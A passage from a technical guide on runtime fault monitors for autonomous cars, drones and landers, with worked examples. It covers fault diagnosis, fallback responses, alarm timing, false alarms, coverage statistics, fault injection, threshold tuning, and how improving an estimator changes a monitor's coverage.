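| Fail | Pass | Lidar | Camera, with its error copied by the fusion |
| Pass | Fail | Fusion | Lidar and camera share the same error |
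| Fail | Fail | Camera | Lidar and fusion, with different errors |

When both tests fail, five combinations of faulty modules fit the results: the camera alone, any two of the three modules, or all three. Only the first involves a single faulty module.

The smallest explanation is not always the most probable one. Suppose the lidar is wrong 1% of the time and the camera 2%, and that a camera error carries over to the fused estimate one time in ten, while a lidar error never does. If only the lidar–camera test fails, the prior probability is 1% for a lidar error and 0.2% for a camera error that carried over, so the lidar is five times as likely to be at fault. If camera errors carried over half the time, the two causes would be equally likely, and ignoring the lidar would be the right choice only half the time. A second version of the method learns such probabilities from labelled examples.

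### Results on Baidu's Apollo

Antonante and colleagues tested the method in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. They monitored obstacle detection, not localization. The system had lidar, camera and radar detectors and a fusion module. For each of the six pairs of these components, three tests (18 in all) compared the number of obstacles, their positions (to within 2.5 m) and their types. The scenes included an overturned truck and a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle.

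| Method | Output faults identified | Module faults identified | Presence of any fault detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph with learned probabilities | 96.7% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of failures | 93.7% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor, in a fixed order | 94.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything connected to a failed test | 89.1% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

These accuracies are the share of all yes-or-no decisions that were correct, and they look high partly because most possible faults are absent most of the time. The graph with learned probabilities found only 67% of the faults, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. It was also the worst at detecting that anything was wrong, because it can attribute a failed test to a false alarm. A team could therefore raise the alarm whenever a test fails and use the graph only to find the cause. The fixed order of reliability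 did almost as well and needs no training data. The random split put some training and test samples only 0.3 seconds apart, so accuracy in new scenes may be lower.

How many faults the graph can identify with certainty depends on how reliable a passing result is. If every test fails whenever something it covers is faulty, the Apollo graph can identify any combination of up to five faults. If a test may wrongly pass, but only when everything it covers is faulty, as when two sensors make the same mistake, the limit falls to three. If a test may pass despite any fault, there is no such guarantee. Tests of this last kind are the easiest to build, and Antonante and colleagues assumed them for the smallest-set method in their experiments.

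In a separate scene, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the test comparing them failed 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop from 8.43 m/s. But the deer then left the radar's field of view, and the lidar and camera both missed it. The detectors' outputs no longer conflicted, so every test passed and the alarm cleared for a short time.

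### Moving to tell faults apart

A robot can sometimes resolve an ambiguous result by moving. Suppose its camera finds few features, either because it faces a blank wall or because the lens is dirty. Each cause has a probability of 50%, and each would produce such an image 90% of the time, so another image from the same place adds no information. If the robot turns towards a full shelf, a clean lens would give a poor image only 10% of the time, but a dirty one still would 90% of the time. If the new image is also poor, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a dirty lens to

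0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes software that automates this choice of motion. For each candidate motion, the software predicts the distribution of test results under every fault on a list. It then picks the motion for which these distributions differ most from one another and from those of a healthy system, with a penalty for leaving the planned path. After each motion, it updates the probability of every fault as in the lens example.

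In a simulation, a spacecraft navigated around an asteroid with one camera. The three possible faults were unwanted rotation, a broken lens and a region with too little visible detail. All the methods, including fixed thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds. For mild faults, only the chosen motions led to a correct diagnosis in all three cases, while random motions did worse.

The method assumes that only one fault is present and that it is on the list. It also needs time and room to move. A hovering drone can usually turn on the spot, but a car in traffic has few harmless motions to choose from.

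### Five responses

A diagnosis is useful only if the vehicle can act on it. The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe. The times for the car assume a speed of 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s².

| Response | What it still needs | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce a sensor's weight or ignore it | The identity of the faulty sensor, and another source for the same quantity | One update |
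| Switch or reset the estimator | A second estimate without the same fault | One update, often after seconds of confirmation |
| Slow down | Speed, and a position good enough to stay in the lane | 2 s to halve the speed |
| Hand over to a person | An attentive person who can see the surroundings | Several seconds, if the person responds |
| Stop or land | Heading and speed for a car, orientation for a drone, and a safe place | 4 s for the car, a minute or more for a drone at 30 m |

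**Ignoring a sensor.** *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024) describes a race car with two satellite receivers. When one degrades, the software uses only the other until the first recovers. For a set list of more serious cases, the car immediately makes a controlled stop. Ignoring a sensor does not remove the error it has already added to the estimate, so a late diagnosis may also require a reset.

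**Switching or resetting.** A reset is only as accurate as the source it uses, but waiting to confirm that source lets the old estimate drift. In *vel gate and gps timeout in EKF for fixed wing*, Tridge (2014) asked how long ArduPilot's filter should wait before it accepts satellite readings again. In his log, an aircraft landed on the runway while the filter placed it over the road. Paul Riseborough replied that early tests had supported waiting about 20 seconds for a fixed-wing aircraft with good inertial data and an airspeed sensor, since satellite glitches normally last up to 10 seconds. A vehicle with poorer sensors could not wait as long.

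**Slowing down** gives every later response more time. The car with the wrong heading, which leaves its lane in 0.7 seconds at 30 m/s, would take 2.1 seconds at 10 m/s.

Reid, Neish and Manning cite a failure rate of about 37% for drivers asked to take over from the vehicle. In their own risk model, they assume that drivers miss 40% of faults and pilots miss 25%. If a monitor catches 90% of failures and drivers respond to 60% of the alarms, together they handle only 54% of failures.

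**Stopping.** *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal of a severe fallback as a minimal risk condition, such as standing safely on the road shoulder. The survey includes a "Blind Safe Stop" for a car that has lost all external positioning, which uses only the wheel speeds and the angle of the steering pinion. These sensors measure how the car moves but not where it started, so any error in the last position and heading remains during the stop. If a car takes 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, a heading error of 0.5 degrees shifts it 0.35 m sideways, while 1.5 degrees shifts it 1.05 m, out of its lane. *Developments in Modern GNSS and Its Impact on Autonomous Vehicle Architectures* (2020) notes that driverless cars carry expensive inertial units so they can pull over when lidar and camera localization fail.

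The vehicle's response should depend partly on how certain the diagnosis is. In the three-module example, the lidar was five times as likely to be at fault as the camera, so ignoring the lidar would be wrong about one time in six. The car could slow down first, which helps whichever sensor is at fault, and ignore the lidar once further evidence supports that.

### Cars, drones and landers

Stopping ends a car's dependence on a faulty position estimate, because a stationary car doesn't use one. The car may still be in danger from traffic behind it, especially in a tunnel or a fast lane.

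A drone has to control its orientation until it touches the ground. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a drone that loses its usable position while under a pilot's control switches to a mode that holds its height or, if the height is also unknown, to one that only keeps it level. Without a pilot, it descends, or terminates the flight if it has no height estimate. In the forum thread *Sudden Motor Stop Mid-Air*, a user asked why the drone had to terminate when the inertial sensors still worked. A developer answered that, from version 1.16, the descent no longer needs a valid altitude. In earlier versions, the fallback depended on the altitude, which could fail together with the main estimate.

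Descending without a position also carries risk. A drone that descends from 30 m at 0.5 m/s stays in the air for another minute, and a wind drift of 0.33 m/s would move it 20 m in that time. ArduPilot's default response leaves the pilot in control of the drone's tilt during the descent, so a pilot with a clear view can steer it away from obstacles. ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe* offers an alternative, in which the drone flies all or part of the way home without its usual position estimate.

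Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, argue that no single fallback is safe everywhere. Their planner therefore computes both a task plan and a plan for escaping to a safe state at every step. The escape plan may use only the sensors that would still work after the failure. Both plans begin with the same action, so the escape remains possible if the alarm comes at the next step.

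In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road. It slowed down before the road and crossed only when it had found an escape plan that ended on the far side. With a second planner, which looked for an escape only after the camera had failed, the drone came down on the road. In another simulation, the camera failed during a landing. The drone with an escape plan flew away safely, while a drone whose planner did not allow for camera failure crashed.

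In both simulations, the drone had a perfect monitor that raised the alarm immediately. The guarantee also requires the position error to stay within an assumed bound until the alarm. A tight bound triggers the escape more often, while a loose one makes the drone fly more cautiously all the time.

A lander cannot stop or return, and it loses altitude while its software decides. At 60 m/s, it descends 300 m during a five-second check. Schiaparelli's software detected the conflict between its sensors but had no better way to continue. Han and colleagues report that the laser range finder on ispace's second lunar lander, Resilience, gave wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres before the lander was lost on 6 June 2025. A lander therefore needs an alternative estimate running before a fault occurs, and a rule for choosing between that estimate and the main one.

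### When the alarm comes too late

The time from the start of a fault to a safe state is the sum of the detection delay, the decision time and the manoeuvre time. For a car approaching a fixed hazard, adding distances is easier. Suppose a fault begins 100 m before a bend and makes the car's estimate place the bend too far ahead, so the car would turn too late. The decision takes 0.5 seconds and the car brakes at 5 m/s².

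| Speed and detection delay | Distance before the alarm | During the decision | While braking | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 1 s | 20 m | 10 m | 40 m | 70 m | Stops 30 m before the bend |
| 20 m/s, 3 s | 60 m | 10 m | 40 m | 110 m | Reaches the bend at 10 m/s |
| 20 m/s, 4.5 s | 90 m | 10 m | 40 m | 140 m | Reaches the bend at full speed |
| 15 m/s, 3 s | 45 m | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 75 m | Stops 25 m before the bend |

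At 20 m/s, the alarm must come within 2.5 seconds for the car to stop in time. An alarm between 2.5 and 4.5 seconds still reduces the speed at the bend, but a later one does not. In the earlier example, an average of 30 innovations needed 34 updates to detect the slow drift, which would take 3.4 seconds at ten updates per second. That is too late to stop in time at 20 m/s, but early enough at 15 m/s, where the limit is about 4.7 seconds.

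Zheng and colleagues criticise many fallback methods for assuming that the system recognises a fault instantly. Real faults often develop gradually, as when a calibration drifts, so the detection delay can be the largest part of the time budget. Default settings can add further delay. According to PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, most failsafes make the drone hold for a set time before they act. This gives a pilot time to respond, but a team has to include it in the decision time.

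### Clearing the alarm

A monitor with a single threshold can switch rapidly between alarm and normal operation. Suppose it raises an alarm when a test ratio exceeds 1, and successive readings are 1.1, 0.9, 1.05, 0.95 and 1.1. That produces three alarms, and a car that followed them would brake and accelerate repeatedly. Hysteresis prevents this by making the alarm harder to clear than to raise. If the ratio had to stay below 0.7 for five seconds before the alarm cleared, the same readings would produce one alarm. However, the car would spend at least five more seconds in the fallback after every alarm, including false ones.

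Hysteresis would not have been enough in the deer scene if the radar had lost the deer for longer than the waiting time. The tests passed because no sensor could reveal the fault any more. A passing test should therefore count towards recovery only if it could still detect the original fault. In the deer scene, recovery should require either that a detector detects the deer again or that there is evidence it has left the road.

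A reset causes a similar problem. If a filter resets to a faulty satellite position, its next innovations from the satellite receiver will be small, because the prediction and the measurement contain the same error. To confirm the new position, the software needs a source that was not used in the reset, such as a recognised landmark.

Systems differ in who, if anyone, can end the fallback. ArduPilot's drones cannot enter autonomous modes until the failure clears, but the pilot can retake control in a manual mode. The planner by Sinha and colleagues never returns to normal operation after an alarm. This is the simplest rule to prove safe, but every false alarm ends the task.

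### The harm from false alarms

An unnecessary stop can cause a rear-end collision, and an unnecessary landing can put a drone on a road or in water. A user in the PX4 forum thread *Failsafe Triggered* reported that drones repeatedly made a "blind land" about 256 to 260 seconds into flight. The satellite signal was good, but the filter had stopped using it for five or six seconds. If the position was still accurate enough after that gap, the landings were unnecessary.

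False alarms can also make people stop responding. The delivery robot's estimator fails 40 times in 1,000 hours, and its monitor catches 20 of those failures. If the monitor also raises 200 false alarms and a remote operator acts on 90% of all alarms, the operator handles 18 failures. A more sensitive monitor catches 30 failures but raises 1,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 34 is real. If the operator then acts on only half of the alarms, they handle 15 failures. The robot is less safe even though the monitor's coverage has risen from 50% to 75%.

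Matching the response to the strength of the evidence reduces this harm. If each of the 1,000 false alarms slows the robot for ten seconds, it spends less than three hours slowed in total. If each one stops it for five minutes until an operator responds, it spends 83 hours stopped. The team can use a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a stricter one for stopping. It should also check how the alarms combine, because PX4 takes the more severe action when several failsafes trigger at once. One oversensitive monitor with a severe response can therefore override the milder responses.

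## Measuring how well a monitor works

Before a team can set thresholds and responses, it has to know how often its monitor misses failures and raises false alarms. The table uses the delivery robot, whose monitor caught 20 of 40 failures in 1,000 hours and raised 200 false alarms, each assumed to have stopped the robot for five minutes.

| Measure | Definition | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, or coverage | Share of failures caught in time | 20 / 40 = 50% |
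| Precision | Share of alarms that are correct | 20 / 220 = 9% |
| False alarms per hour | False alarms divided by operating hours | 200 / 1,000 = 0.2 |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of a failure to its alarm | Median of 1.5 s, for example |
| Availability lost | Share of time spent in unnecessary fallbacks | 16.7 h / 1,000 h = 1.7% |

Recall depends on whether the team counts failures or failing seconds. If a test contains nine failures of one second and one of 91 seconds, a monitor that detects only the long one catches 91% of the failing seconds but 10% of the failures.

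A monitor's score also depends on which alarms count. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *OLED* both accept an alarm at any point in a failed run, even before anything has gone wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), 29% to 38% of one monitor's alarms on two groups of tasks came before the failure started. Some of these may have been useful early warnings, and others may have been false alarms in runs that happened to fail later. A team should decide before the test how early an alarm can come and still count, for example two seconds before the failure starts.

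The same rule accepts late alarms. *EgoOddball* (2026) compared FIPER, a failure detector for robots that handle objects, with a clock that raises an alarm once a run has lasted longer than 95% of successful runs. On a stacking task, failed runs last longer, so the clock caught 99% of them, while FIPER caught about 84%. On a sorting task, the clock caught 56% of failed runs, fewer than FIPER.

A median delay includes only the failures the monitor caught, so a monitor that misses every slow drift can still look fast. Measuring the share of all failures caught before a deadline avoids this problem. For the car approaching a bend at 20 m/s, the deadline was 2.5 seconds.

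### The effect on the whole vehicle

Guerin and colleagues score the vehicle's safety S and its progress with the mission M, and average each score over the test. They then compare the vehicle with and without the monitor, and with a perfect estimator:

safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(estimator alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect estimator) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(estimator alone) − M(with monitor)

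The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored estimator. In the simplest scoring, an undetected failure scores 0 for safety, a false alarm scores 0 for the mission, and everything else scores 1. If 4% of estimates fail and the monitor catches 75% of them, the safety gain is 0.03 and the residual hazard is 0.01. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the availability cost is 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.019. These figures only restate the recall and the false alarm rate, but the three measures add information when the scores are based on what happens to the vehicle.

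Guerin and colleagues tested this in 53 simulations of a car that had to brake for a pedestrian, with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard when scored on the pedestrian detector's errors, at an availability cost of 0.065. When scored on accidents, it prevented only half of the roughly eight that occurred without it, at an availability cost of 0.80. That availability cost was so high partly because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the simulation.

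In the emergency-landing test by Guerin and colleagues, a monitor checked possible landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when judged site by site, but about a third when judged by where the drone finally landed. Rejecting a good site sometimes left the drone with no other, so it came down by parachute wherever it was.

*MOON* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for robots that follow written directions. After an alarm, the software clears part of its memory and tries to recover. On one benchmark, this saved about 164 runs that would have failed but made about 68 others fail that would have succeeded.

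### Precision when failures are rare

Precision depends on how common failures are as well as on the monitor. If failures fill a share π of the operating time, and the monitor flags a share r of the failing time and a share f of the good time, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With thresholds tuned on healthy data, the jitter monitor by Lanegger and colleagues had a recall of 56.5% and a false alarm rate of 1.5% on the lidar estimator. Their recordings contained many failures, and 86% of the alarms were correct. The table holds both rates fixed and varies only how common failures are.

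| Share of time with a failure | Seconds flagged correctly in 100,000 | Seconds flagged wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,650 | 1,350 | 81% |
| 1% | 565 | 1,485 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 57 | 1,499 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% | 6 | 1,500 | 0.4% |

If a vehicle's estimate failed 0.1% of the time, the monitor would wrongly flag about 27 seconds for every second it flagged correctly. The AUROC would not reflect this ratio, because it does not depend on how common failures are.

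If the monitor judges the estimate once a second, a false alarm rate of 1.5% produces about 54 false alarms an hour. Consecutive false alarms often have the same cause, such as a sharp turn. If they came in groups of six, the vehicle would have nine separate false alarms an hour. A report should give the number after grouping and state the grouping rule, for example that alarms less than five seconds apart count as one.

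The false alarm rate would have to drop to 0.057%, or about two seconds an hour, for half the flagged seconds to be correct at the same recall. Waiting for three flagged seconds in a row would remove isolated false alarms, but it would add two seconds of delay and miss the shortest failures.

### How many failures a test needs

If a monitor catches all of about 300 independent failures, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of failures. A monitor that misses 1% would catch all of n independent failures with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Each miss raises the number of failures required. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a general shortcut for such tests, which is that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Here, each trial is a system failure, and the failure rate is the share that the monitor misses.

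| Coverage to demonstrate | Failures needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The delivery robot's monitor needed 97.5% coverage to meet the permitted rate of missed failures. Demonstrating this requires the monitor to detect 119 failures without a miss, which takes about 3,000 hours of driving. The test becomes much longer if the monitor's true coverage is only slightly above the requirement, as *CORE-RL* (2026) notes for the certification of learned robot controllers.

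Small tests give imprecise estimates of a monitor's coverage. For example, the match-rate alarm for MASt3R-SLAM caught 9 of 11 failed runs, which is consistent with coverage between 48% and 98%.

These calculations require independent failures, but the consecutive seconds of a single failure are not independent. When a car loses its position in a tunnel for a minute, every second has the same cause, so the monitor tends to detect all of them or none. Five such failures contain 300 failing seconds. If the monitor flags every one, a team that treats the seconds as independent would report a coverage of at least 99%, although five independent failures only support a claim of at least 55%.

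Separate failures can also be related. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may share a setup or an operator, and failures at one site often share a cause. A common approximation divides the number of failures by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number per site and ρ is the correlation between results at the same site. With ten failures at each of 30 sites and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 failures count as about 55 independent failures.

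### Where the failures come from

Few teams can wait for 300 natural failures, so most add artificial ones.

| Source | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Field recordings | Real failures in their real proportions | Few failures, often without a reference |
| Simulation | Exact position, and repeatable drives | Missing effects that nobody modelled |
| Deliberate degradation | Many failures of a chosen kind | Conditions may differ from natural ones |
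| Fault injection | Rare hardware and software faults on demand | Unknown relation to the real mix of faults |

**Field recordings.** A fleet that saves data only around alarms discards every failure its monitor missed, so its measured recall will be close to 100% whatever the true value. It should also save randomly chosen stretches of data. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend recording all frames and sensor values for later labelling, and repeating the evaluation periodically because conditions change.

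In simulation, a team can run the same drive with and without the monitor and see which accidents it prevents. The team can also corrupt the estimate directly. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a racing-car simulator that can delay the localization output, add an offset or noise, or multiply a value by a constant.

**Deliberate degradation.** A team can provoke failures during a drive or flight, or use software to add fog or blur to good recordings. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) searches for the level of degradation at which an estimator fails. On one driving recording with artificial night and fog, the error of ORB-SLAM3, a camera-based system, rose from 0.3 m to 28 m as visibility fell from 24 m to 21 m. The search found this boundary in 8 trials, compared with 37 for a step-by-step sweep. Recordings near this boundary are useful test cases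 because a monitor that only detects dense fog might miss the first failures.

In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) compared two learned camera trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, to check whether artificial weather leads to the same conclusions as real weather. DROID-SLAM did better in artificial rain and fog, and also in real rain and winter conditions. The results for evening light disagreed. DROID-SLAM's error was 5.5 m lower than DPVO's when brightness and contrast were altered, but 10.9 m higher on a real evening drive. The real and artificial drives followed different routes, so weather may not explain the whole difference. Stronger artificial weather also did not always make tracking harder, as DROID-SLAM's error fell from 112 m to 88 m when artificial rain increased from the lowest to the highest level.

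The image format can change how a system fails, so a test on one format can miss a more dangerous failure on another. MASt3R-SLAM failed visibly on dark raw camera data. When Rajule and colleagues converted the frames from one dark exposure to the ordinary 8-bit format, it failed silently, recording one pose and making no recovery attempts.

**Fault injection.** Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that public driving datasets cover bad weather much better than hardware, calibration and software faults. They provide 94 routines that add faults to recordings (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity. The faults come in bursts of consecutive frames, and the software labels every frame with the type and severity of its fault. These labels do not show whether the position estimate failed,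 since a few dead pixels may do no harm. A team testing a monitor therefore still has to measure the position error and count only the injections that pushed it over the alert limit.

### Why injected faults can mislead

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, show mathematically that a monitor's coverage depends on the estimator it is paired with and on the mix of faults and operating conditions. A change in that mix can in principle move the coverage to any value from 0 to 100%. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of sensor dropouts and 40% of slow drifts. Its coverage is about 70% in a test with equal numbers of each, but about 46% in the field if nine out of ten real failures are slow drifts.

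Popov and Strigini describe one case where injection should give a trustworthy figure. To test a computer's protection against cosmic rays, engineers can expose it to stronger radiation of the same kind. This makes faults more frequent but should not change the mix of faults, unless a second fault arrives before the computer has dealt with the first. The same argument doesn't work for software bugs, because nobody knows how the injected bugs relate to the undiscovered ones. Even a ranking of two products by their coverage of injected bugs may be wrong. Popov and Strigini still consider injection clearly useful for debugging, since a monitor that misses a simple injected fault needs fixing whatever the real mix is.

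Their equations also show a mistake that a team can make when calculating coverage from real failures. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures on open streets and 50% in tunnels. The car spends only 5% of its time in tunnels, but 80% of its failures happen there. Weighting the two figures by their shares of failures gives the correct coverage, 59%. Weighting them by driving time gives 93%.

### Labelling without a reference

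To count misses and false alarms, a team has to know when the estimate was wrong. Lanegger and colleagues labelled their flights mostly by checking whether three estimators agreed on velocity in windows of 0.1 seconds. If two agreed to within 0.2 m/s, both counted as healthy, and the third counted as faulty if it differed from both by more than that. Two estimators with the same error would both count as healthy. A steady velocity error of 0.19 m/s could also pass as healthy, although in about three seconds it would shift the position estimate by 0.55 m, the alert limit in the lane example. The start of a failure is especially hard to label this way, which makes the detection delay hard to measure.

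When failures are rare, a few wrong labels can distort the measured recall. Suppose the estimate fails 0.1% of the time, and the labels also mark 0.1% of the good time as failed. Then about half of the labelled failures are not real failures. A monitor with a true recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1.5% would appear to catch only 46% of failures.

Labels should come from information the monitor does not use. If a monitor compares the lidar with the camera and the labels come from the same comparison, the test can only confirm that the monitor and the labels agree. Rajule and colleagues did not use their match rate to make the labels. For the dark recordings, they counted a run as working if it had at least 50 keyframes and the software could align its trajectory with the reference. Both failures their alarm missed came from a recording of only 281 frames, where 50 keyframes is hard to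 reach, so the labels may partly explain the misses.

Without a surveyed reference, a team can still compute a better trajectory after the drive, because offline software can use later measurements as well as earlier ones. Markers at surveyed points along the route provide an independent check. The team should label periods "unknown" where the remaining uncertainty is larger than the margin to the alert limit, and report how much time these periods cover and how the results change if all of them count as failed.

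### Thresholds and unfamiliar places

A team that tries many signals and thresholds on the same recordings will find some that appear to work only by chance. Suppose it tries 100 useless signals on ten runs, and each signal has an even chance of classifying any run correctly. The probability that at least one signal classifies nine or more runs correctly is about two in three.

The usual protection is to use separate data for building the monitor, setting its threshold and testing it. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) kept its test data out of the first two steps. It tested three monitors on 79 datasets with noise, bad weather, unknown objects and other unusual inputs, and found the monitors no more accurate overall than random guessing. On ordinary images, each monitor made the whole system less accurate than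 the classifier alone.

Writing down the pass criteria before the test also helps. *Noctif3R* (2026), a study of SLAM in very low light, set three criteria in advance for a monitor meant to predict silent failures, and the monitor failed all three. At the lowest light levels its AUROC was 50%, no better than guessing, and a simple estimate of the available light beat it with at most a sixtieth of the computing time.

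Recordings should be split into tuning and test sets by place rather than by frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *MOON* set its alarm thresholds on new routes through familiar buildings to give false alarm rates of 10% and 7.5% on two benchmarks, but in unfamiliar buildings the rates were 13.0% and 8.0%. With recordings from five sites, a team can tune on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until it has tested on every site. It should report the result for the worst site as well as the average. The team should also test on sensors it didn't use for tuning, since a threshold can fail on a new camera, as the one for MASt3R-SLAM's match rate did.

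The number of test sites also limits what we can conclude. If a monitor works at ten randomly chosen new sites, we can be 95% confident only that it would fail at no more than 26% of all such sites.

### What a monitor report should contain

- The versions of the estimator, monitor and sensors, and the operating area.
- The error that counts as a failure, how long it must last, and when the delay starts.
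- The number of independent failures by cause and source, with the coverage and its 95% interval for each cause.
- The share of failures caught before the deadline, and the distribution of delays.
- False alarms per hour of ordinary operation after grouping, and the precision at the expected failure rate.
- The availability lost, and the accidents prevented and caused, with the real fallback active.
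- The source of the labels, and the amount of time labelled "unknown".
- The data used to set the thresholds, and separate results for sites and sensors left out of tuning.
- The result of a trivial alarm on the same data, such as a clock or a light meter.

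## How improving the estimator changes the monitor's value

Undetected failures can be predicted by measuring the estimator's failure rate and the monitor's coverage separately, then multiplying the failure rate by one minus the coverage. This takes much less testing than waiting for undetected failures, but improving the estimator can change the coverage, depending on which failures are removed. Suppose the delivery robot has 40 failures in 1,000 hours, made up of 20 sensor dropouts, of which the monitor catches 18, and 20 slow drifts, of which it catches 2. If the team halves the failures to 20 and coverage stays at 50%, 10 will go undetected. Removing all the dropouts would instead leave 18 undetected, while removing all the drifts would leave 2.

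| Improvement to the estimator | Failures left | Caught | Undetected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Removes half of each type | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Removes all the dropouts | 20 | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Removes all the drifts | 20 | 18 | 2 | 90% |

Removing the dropouts halves the failure rate but prevents only two undetected failures. The robot makes fewer unnecessary stops, but it is hardly safer.

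### Why a monitor has no coverage of its own

Popov and Strigini model a primary component, such as an estimator, and a checker, such as a monitor. At each step the primary receives a demand, which consists of its inputs and internal state, and produces an output. The checker receives both the demand and the output, so what it has to check depends on the primary.

Their example is a program that computes the sine of x, with a check that the result does not exceed 1. At x = 1.5, where the correct answer is about 1.00, the check catches a faulty program that outputs 1.3 but misses one that outputs 0.5. Likewise, two estimators can fail on the same wet floor, one with a sudden jump that an innovation test catches and the other with a slow drift that it misses.

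The model also gives the error that comes from multiplying averages:

undetected failures = mean(θ) × (1 − mean(C)) − cov(θ, C)

Here θ is the primary's failure rate on a given demand, C is the checker's coverage on that demand, and the means are over all demands in operation. The covariance is negative if the checker is weakest where the primary fails most. In the earlier tunnel example, coverage averaged over driving time was 93%, but the monitor caught only 59% of failures. If the car fails 0.04 times an hour, 93% coverage would leave 0.003 undetected failures an hour. The covariance is −0.0135, so the true rate is 0.016, more than five times as high.

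A new estimator version changes θ, and it can also change C if the failures take a different form. The covariance can have either sign, so ignoring it does not give a safe upper limit. Popov and Strigini find that an improvement is certain to help only if it corrects some failures and causes none on demands the component used to handle correctly. Retuning a filter or retraining a network changes nearly every output slightly, so a team can rarely show that the new version meets this condition.

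### Five training stages of a simulated driver

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this problem occurs in practice. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved it at five stages. A separate monitor tracked obstacles ahead and estimated their relative speed using lidar, which the network did not use. It triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to stop normally. The monitor contained no learned parts and stayed the same throughout.

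At each stage, the car drove the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic conditions and four random seeds. A trip ended at the first crash or at the destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed each recorded trip and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before any crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that this braking prevented. The table shows the results in normal traffic, with 15 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians.

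| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes prevented per km | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.72 | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.38 | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.46 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.39 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.17 | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the driver's own crash rate fell by 0.21 per km. The rate of crashes that the monitor could prevent fell by the same amount, so the combined rate hardly changed. By stage 5, the driver had learned to avoid crashes that the monitor was already preventing.

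In heavier traffic, the better driver made the car less safe.

| Traffic | Change in crashes without the monitor, stage 2 to 5 | Coverage | Change in crashes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −42% | 76% to 57% | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | −33% | 73% to 54% | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | −26% | 75% to 60% | +18% |
| Twice both | −26% | 74% to 60% | +14% |

With the monitor active, the stage 2 car crashed least in all four conditions, but a team choosing a version by the driver's crash rate without the monitor would pick stage 5. With the monitor, the stage 5 car averaged 0.174 crashes per km across the conditions. Multiplying its crash rate without the monitor by the coverage measured at stage 2 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

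The fall in coverage is much too large to be due to chance. The rise in crashes is less certain, because each condition had only 600 trips, with at most one crash per trip. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and the 4% rise in normal traffic could easily be due to chance. All five stages came from one training run, so another run might show a different pattern.

The simulated car was very immature, since even the stage 5 driver crashed every 3.4 km on its own. The monitor checked the car's actions, not a position estimate. False alarms could not cause crashes, because the replay ignored any alert raised more than two seconds before a crash. In normal traffic at stage 5, the monitor raised unnecessary alerts in 0.6% of simulation steps, or about 220 steps an hour, and a real car might have braked for some of them. Terrosi and colleagues say the result proves that the effect can occur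 but does not show how common it is in real vehicles.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody appears to have replicated the driving experiment, and the nearest evidence from perception partly conflicts with its result. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues trained four image classifiers and saved 21 versions of each for *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022). They measured how well three monitors separated ordinary test images from images of unfamiliar objects, house numbers and random noise.

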